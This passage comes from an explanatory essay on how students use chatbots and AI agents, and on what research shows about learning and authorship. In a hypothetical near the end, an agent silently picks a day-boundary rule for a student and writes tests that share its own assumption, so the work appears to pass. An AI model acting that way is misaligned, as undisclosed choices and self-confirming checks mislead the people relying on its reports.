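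Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the original study's statistics and interpretation. They calculate that a study with this design needs about 159 participants to detect medium-sized effects reliably. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data and did not clearly explain how they had allowed for chance findings. If the groups did not differ, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 significant results. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately after the switch.

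They also object to the claim that people's thinking suffers more as they hand over more of a task. The search-engine group had outside help too, yet they quoted their essays about as well as the group with no tools. If the problem with quoting is real, it seems to come from letting AI write the text and not from using tools in general.

The most important criticism for judging authorship is that quoting a sentence is different from understanding an argument. Eva might be unable to repeat a line of her essay but still able to explain all nine of her claims. AI's sentences may also be more complex and so harder to repeat. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments, which would be a better test, but did not report the answers, as Stanković and colleagues note.

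Stanković and colleagues also point out that the ownership questions measured perceived authorship, so participants may have been accurately describing how much they had written. This weakens the claim that ChatGPT reduced their sense of "cognitive agency", but it makes their answers more useful as evidence of how much of the essays they wrote. People who say they wrote little of a text and can't quote it probably did write less of it.

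The study had no test of knowledge or skill, so it doesn't show that participants learned less. The brain data don't show this either. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, since it can indicate deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. She also said that the study can't show what habitual use does to people's thinking. Adam Green, a neuroscientist who was not involved, pointed out that participants wrote their fourth essay on a topic they had already covered. Repetition might explain some of what looked like a lasting effect of ChatGPT.

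The participants who switched the other way, from no tools to ChatGPT, showed more connectivity, which Green found surprising. Kosmyna suggested that when students start using AI may matter. The group is too small to settle this, but the result fits the idea that a student who has already worked out an argument, as Ana had, can compare AI's answer with it.

A teacher can test understanding more directly than by asking for a quotation. She could wait a week, then ask Eva and Farid to state their arguments without looking at their essays, and to say which claims they would give up if the library depended on fines to pay for its children's books. Farid might do better than Eva because he had to understand the chatbot's claims at least well enough to put most of them into his own words, while Eva left much of the wording to the chatbot. If he can answer the new question and would change his mind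 where his reasons failed, he has come to own an argument that he did not generate. Eva may have to reread her essay before she can defend her argument, even though she generated most of it.

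## Signs of the shift in problem solving

Eva and Farid's teacher has to judge their arguments about whether the town library should drop its fines, because nobody can look up the answer. If she set a mathematics problem or a programming exercise instead, she and her students could often check the answer in seconds. But it would be harder to tell whether a student had worked out the solution, because a copied one may be identical.

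Suppose a farmer has 40 metres of fencing and wants the largest possible rectangular pen against a wall. A chatbot recommends 20 metres along the wall and 10 metres out from it, which gives 200 square metres. A student can confirm that this uses exactly 40 metres of fence and that the few other shapes she tries are smaller. But she didn't set up the problem, and she won't learn from these checks that the farmer's wall is only 15 metres long. With a wall that short, the recommended pen would need 45 metres of fence, and the largest he could build with 40 would be 15 metres by 12.5.

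Most of the thinking in problem solving is deciding what the problem is, breaking it into steps and noticing when something doesn't fit. In programming, software can also detect some errors by running the student's code and reporting that it fails. A student could hand all of this work to AI and still get every answer right, so a teacher who wants to know what the student did needs a record of how they worked.

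### Asking for help and using it

*RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately codes how students ask a chatbot for help and what they do with the reply. It uses three modes from ICAP, a scheme for classifying learners' visible behaviour, and omits the interactive mode because that mode fits task-focused chats poorly.

| Mode | Asking for help | Using the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Signals that she needs help, for example by pasting in the instructions | Accepts it as given, by pasting it, retyping it or reading it and moving on |
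| Active | Says what she needs help with, such as a particular error | Analyses it, for example by customising the code or asking what a symbol means |
| Constructive | Decides what form the help should take, such as a hint | Adapts it, for example by experimenting or writing her own code from an explanation |

Students can combine any way of asking the chatbot with any way of using its answers, which gives nine patterns. They rely on the chatbot most when they are passive in both asking and using.

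Coders label each *segment*, which is a run of messages about one piece of knowledge together with the student's edits to her work. If a segment contains signs of several modes, the coder records the one in which the student relies least on the AI. Coders also look at neighbouring segments, because a student may paste in some code and show only in her next question that she has thought about it.

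Jin and colleagues interpret each pattern by considering whether the student had already mastered the knowledge involved, according to a test beforehand. They also consider whether that knowledge is *focal*, meaning that the lesson aims to teach it, or merely *supporting*. In a statistics lesson that uses the programming language Python, the meaning of a p-value is focal and Python's syntax is supporting. A student who copies syntax may lose little, but one who copies the interpretation of a p-value misses what the lesson aims to teach.

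### Six messages from Gita

Suppose Gita is writing a program that prices bicycle hire. The first 30 minutes are free, each further half hour, or part of one, costs £1, and nobody pays more than £8 a day. Her teacher chose the exercise to teach rounding up and testing. Gita sends a chatbot six messages.

In the first, she pastes in the opening instruction, to work out the length of a hire from its start and end times, and copies the chatbot's code into her program. She is passive both in asking and in using the reply.

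Her program then charges £1 for a hire of 65 minutes. Her second message is an example of active help-seeking. She explains that the price should be £2, because the 35 paid minutes include one full half hour and part of another, and asks which line is losing the extra five minutes. The chatbot explains the error and supplies a new version, but Gita uses the reply passively, pasting in the code without reading the explanation.

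The course's automatic checker rejects the new version, which charges £2 for exactly an hour when it should charge £1. Gita's third message is "still wrong", and she pastes in whatever comes back. Her second and third messages are both about rounding, so the coder treats them as one segment and records active asking with passive use. The third message alone would count as passive asking with passive use.

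Next she has to add the £8 limit. In her fourth message, she asks for an example of limiting a number in a different program and tells the chatbot not to write her code. In her fifth, she asks what one function in the example does, and then she writes the line herself. This segment is constructive in both respects.

In her sixth message, Gita again makes a passive request by pasting in a whole instruction, this time the final one, which tells her to test her program. The chatbot suggests trying hires close to the points where the price changes. Gita uses the reply constructively, working out by hand what hires of 30, 31 and 60 minutes should cost and writing three tests.

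Gita did real validation in her second message, where she found a case that went wrong and said exactly what was wrong with it. A teacher who read only her messages would probably be most impressed by this one. But AI repaired the code, and she may understand rounding no better than before. If she got the rounding question wrong in the test beforehand, she missed the most learning by copying this repair. Copying the code for start and end times mattered less, because the exercise was not meant to teach that.

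### The trial with web-programming students

Jin and colleagues tried their framework in a university course on web programming. Students had 20 minutes to build a to-do list application in six steps, with a chatbot available, and took the same ten-question test before and after. The researchers analysed 79 chat logs containing 1,362 messages, along with 2,708 records of code edits, and divided the work into 427 segments.

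In 44% of the segments, students were passive both in how they asked the chatbot for help and in how they used its replies. In 46 segments, they pasted the instructions into the chatbot and then pasted its reply into their code. Reliance was probably higher than this, because the researchers left out another 11 logs in which students had copied code from an outside source, presumably another chatbot.

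How students asked questions and how they used the answers differed in mode in 46% of segments, so a coder who looked only at the questions would often have misjudged what students did with the answers. More engaged asking was only weakly associated with more engaged use (0.09, where 1 would be perfect). Students who were passive in both tended to stay that way in the next segment.

Students relied on the chatbot in much the same way for focal knowledge whether or not they had already mastered it. This worries Jin and colleagues because students would do better to put their effort into what they don't yet know. The pattern may be due less to laziness than to students being unable to tell which part they don't understand, which leaves them little choice but to ask for help with all of it. Of the 91 students surveyed, only 2 said they had no particular strategy for using the chatbot, but 17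 had trouble working out what to ask or how to ask it, and 18 struggled to interpret its replies.

The average test score rose from 6 to 9 out of 10. Each additional segment in which students asked actively but used the answer passively was associated with a final score about 0.6 points lower, while each segment of passive asking and constructive use was associated with a score about 0.4 points higher. These results fit the idea that how students use an answer matters more than how well they ask for it. Yet segments that were passive in both respects had no clear relation to the score, which is strange if copying lowers scores. Perhaps the students who asked a precise question and then pasted in the answer had got stuck. Jin and colleagues say they have not established a strong link between the patterns and learning.

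They also tested whether language models could do the coding, using 150 of the segments they had coded by hand. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged segments that are really passive with the share of passive segments the model finds. The best models scored 0.81 for passive asking and 0.76 for passive use, where 1 is a perfect score.

Jin and colleagues call this comparable to the agreement between human coders, but a fairer comparison uses all three modes. Across all three, the best models chose the right mode for 72% of segments when coding questions and 63% when coding use, while the human coders had agreed on 84% and 72%. A teacher could use such a model to find out where her class tends to copy, but not to accuse Gita of copying.

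### What a student puts into a prompt

Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, look only at the student's prompts. They had been sorting prompts with Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of mental tasks that runs from remembering to creating. But asking AI to design a database counted as "creating", even if the student had done none of the designing. They replaced Bloom's taxonomy with the Human Agency Depth Taxonomy, which sorts prompts by how much the student says about her own project, how much of the system she takes into account, and whether she or AI defines the problem.

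| Tier | What the student does in the prompt | Share of 962 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Passes on the task and adds nothing of her own | 15.8% |
| T1 | Asks a factual or how-to question that any student could ask | 25.1% |
| T2 | Requests a particular component, such as a formula | 17.9% |
| T3 | Requests something and states the constraints it must meet | 5.3% |
| T4 | Supplies evidence from something she has built and asks for a diagnosis | 12.4% |
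| T5 | Sets out alternatives or "what if" conditions and explores the trade-offs | 23.6% |

Gita's messages come out very differently under the two schemes.

| Part of Gita's program | Asking | Using | Tier of each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of hire | Passive | Passive | T0 |
| Rounding up | Active | Passive | T4, then T0 |
| The £8 limit | Constructive | Constructive | T1, T1 |
| Testing | Passive | Constructive | T0 |

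The question whose answer she copied gets her highest tier, while the message that led her to write her own tests gets the lowest. This isn't a coding mistake, since Shakiba and Chaffey don't claim to measure what happens after the prompt, but the tiers alone aren't enough to tell who authored the solution.

The prompts came from journals that 105 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney kept over ten weeks. Shakiba and Chaffey stress that students contributed something beyond delegation in 84.2% of prompts. That figure includes T1 prompts, in which students asked what a term means. Such questions contribute very little to a solution, and without them the figure is 59%. The students also chose which conversations to record, and may have left out the ones they were least proud of.

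One of the main findings, that students rarely state constraints, depends on a fine distinction between two codes, T3 (stating constraints) and T5. The two researchers both coded 261 of the prompts and disagreed on only 33. In 29 of those, the first chose T5 and the second chose T3. Using the second coder's judgement throughout would raise T3's share from about 5% to about 16%.

### Deadlines, and why agency is not a ladder

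Students may give up authorship under deadline pressure by delegating more tasks to AI, but the evidence from Shakiba and Chaffey is inconclusive. In weeks with deadlines, 19.8% of prompts simply handed the task to the AI, compared with 13.3% in other weeks. However, some students wrote many more prompts than others, and a few heavy users can shift these percentages. When Shakiba and Chaffey allowed for this, the estimated rise in the odds of delegation shrank from 61% to 28%, with a margin of error from a 7% fall to a 75% rise. Among the 27 students who kept the journal most regularly, 12 delegated a larger share of their prompts in deadline weeks, 8 a smaller share and 7 the same.

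A typical student in this group used five of the six tiers over the semester. About 32% of the variation in tier was between students and 68% was between prompts by the same student, so a single prompt is a poor guide to the student who wrote it. Shakiba and Chaffey's statistical model had already allowed for the phase of the work, so the 68% is variation that phase leaves unexplained. It therefore doesn't support their conclusion that agency depended more on phase than on the student.

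There is better evidence that the kinds of prompts students write vary with the project phase. T5 prompts made up 48% of prompts in the week when students worked out what their system should do, but under 10% in the final weeks, when they were building and testing it. Over the same period, T4 prompts rose from 6% to 18%. A teacher who treated the tiers as scores from one to five would think students were becoming less active.

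Shakiba and Chaffey argue that agency is not a ladder in this sense. A student can't diagnose a program before she has one, and has less reason to compare designs once she has chosen one. This is right, and it is another case where a change in tasks can look like a change in the student. But lectures changed along with the work, and the class was learning to use AI for requirements in the week when T5 was most common. The argument is also less convincing for T0, because a student who hands a whole problem to AI contributes nothing to framing it at any stage, though doing so may sometimes be sensible.

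### Taking AI away afterwards

Gita's precise question about rounding may show that she was learning to debug, or only that she had already learned to do so at school. Records of AI use reveal the skills people already have much more readily than the skills they are forming, a problem that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* calls the "stock–formation gap". Researchers have to test students without AI to find out what they have learned.

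*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of high school mathematics students. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that gave hints without revealing answers, and a third without AI. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems, but did no better on the test than those without AI.

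During the exercise, students using the ordinary chatbot apparently delegated work they needed to practise, and their lower test scores reflect a loss of learning. The test doesn't show whether they had become less willing to work things out for themselves.

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) comes closer to measuring part of agency. The researchers gave 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers, two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the researchers report 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster on the tasks.

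The largest gap was on questions about debugging. A typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while a typical participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that resolving errors on their own taught people how the library works. Programmers who are worse at finding errors are also less able to validate what AI writes, so the gap is evidence that participants who used AI were less able to validate its code, though not that they were less inclined to.

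Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| What they did with AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
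| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The people in the first and last rows asked for help in much the same way at the start, but they differed in what they did with the code they got. Jin and colleagues want to capture this distinction. Retyping the code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the score, which fits their decision to count both as passive. But the groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to them, so the best scorers may simply have been more curious. The participants were also told to work as fast as they could and received a flat fee, so they had little reason to study the library.

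### A tutor that few students used

In October 2026, Liu, Sweet and colleagues at the University of Maryland released what looks like the most alarming result. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, they randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 undergraduates, to offer their classes an AI tutor or teach as usual. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those offered the tutor. Recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

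The students' requests don't suggest much authorship. About 74% were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% for practice or test preparation, and under 1% for feedback on the student's own work. But a student who asks for an explanation may be about to solve the problem herself, and Liu and colleagues say these categories are not direct evidence of cognitive offloading.

It is doubtful that the tutor caused the drop in grades. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it just once. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower. If the tutor harmed only its users, their grades would have had to fall by nearly two standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Access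 might have affected other students indirectly, for instance if instructors changed how they taught. With only 30 instructors, differences in teaching or marking could also have affected grades considerably.

Even if the estimate is right, it measures only the effect of offering students this particular tutor. At the end of the term, only two instructors had it set to guide students towards answers instead of supplying them. Final grades are also a less direct measure of learning than a supervised test, since students in either group could have used another chatbot for coursework. Lower participation does not necessarily mean less agency, because a student may skip an online discussion after relying on AI to think for her, or because she finds the discussion dull.

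Other experiments have found that AI helps. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke studied 334 university students preparing for an exam and found that access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first. This result is evidence against a rule that students should always struggle alone before turning to AI, though it comes from one study session.

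The design of the practice seems to matter. In an experiment reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), students did mathematics exercises, some of them under a rule that they had to get three in a row right. Combining this rule with AI help produced the most encouraging results on a later test, but the gains were only marginally significant.

A gain in learning doesn't show that students had more agency. A student who follows a good tutor's hints all term may learn a lot of algebra without ever deciding what to try next, while another may choose her own methods and test them carefully but learn little because the problems were too hard. The experiments measured what students knew afterwards. None of them gave students an unfamiliar problem, left AI available and recorded whether they still framed the problem and checked the result themselves.

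### Directing an AI agent

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent can write a program from a description, test it and correct many of its own mistakes. Someone who uses agents well might object that the research above emphasizes the wrong skills. Architects don't lay bricks and film directors rarely operate the camera, yet people credit them with authorship of their buildings and films. On this view, a student could be a program's author without writing its code.

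The objection is partly right. Scardamalia wanted students to take over setting goals, planning and judging whether work is good enough, and a student can do all of that while an AI agent writes the code. But architects get credit for the decisions they make, and a student who gives the agent only a vague request is more like a client asking a builder for "a nice house".

Suppose Hugo and Iris both use an agent for Gita's exercise. Hugo pastes in the assignment. The agent writes the program and a set of tests, the program passes them all, and Hugo hands it in.

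Iris first notices that the assignment doesn't say when a "day" begins. A bicycle taken at 4 p.m. and returned at 8 the next morning costs £8 if the limit covers any 24 hours, but £16 if a new day starts at midnight. She chooses the 24-hour rule because customers would resent paying double for one night. Before the agent starts, she writes down what five different hires should cost. The agent's first version charges £16 for the overnight hire, so she sends it back.

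The agent also had to choose a rule for Hugo, and he doesn't know that it did. Its tests passed because they used the same rule as its code. Iris framed the problem and validated the result by her own standard, so she is the author of the program's design but not of its code. If the lesson was about rounding, she may not have learned it.

For delegation to amount to authorship, then, a student would have to do most of what Iris did:

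- decide what problem the program should solve and what would count as success, before seeing a solution
- understand how the agent has divided up the work, well enough to question it
- check the result in ways the agent didn't choose
- give reasons for the main decisions, and revise them when the reasons change.

*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) suggests describing agency by who can choose, veto, override, contest or audit a decision. Having these powers is not enough. Hugo could have used any of them, but he used none because he never noticed that there was a decision to make.

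Even if an agent gets each decision right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of 40 decisions is wrong. Nobody could check everything an agent does, and a student who checks badly may reject good work, so Iris needs to know which decisions to check. For that, she has to understand something about pricing, programs and how they go wrong.

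Delegating well is hard for beginners. The Sydney students seldom stated constraints, although they had lessons on how to do it. Shakiba and Chaffey suspect that the students didn't yet know enough about their systems. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because people using agents have even less to work out, but they didn't test this. If they are right, students who delegate everything from the start may never learn enough to delegate well.

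Students may not all need to learn to code by hand before using an AI agent. An architect has to know what a wall can carry, but she can learn that without laying bricks. Students could likewise practise writing specifications and finding faults in an agent's work. Researchers have not yet established how much hand-coding students would also need.

A teacher could change the task to find out whether Hugo or Iris directed the work. Suppose the hire company now lets customers pause a hire for lunch. Before either student reopens the agent, the teacher could ask them whether the pause should count towards the free half hour, which parts of the program would have to change, and what a hire with a pause should cost.
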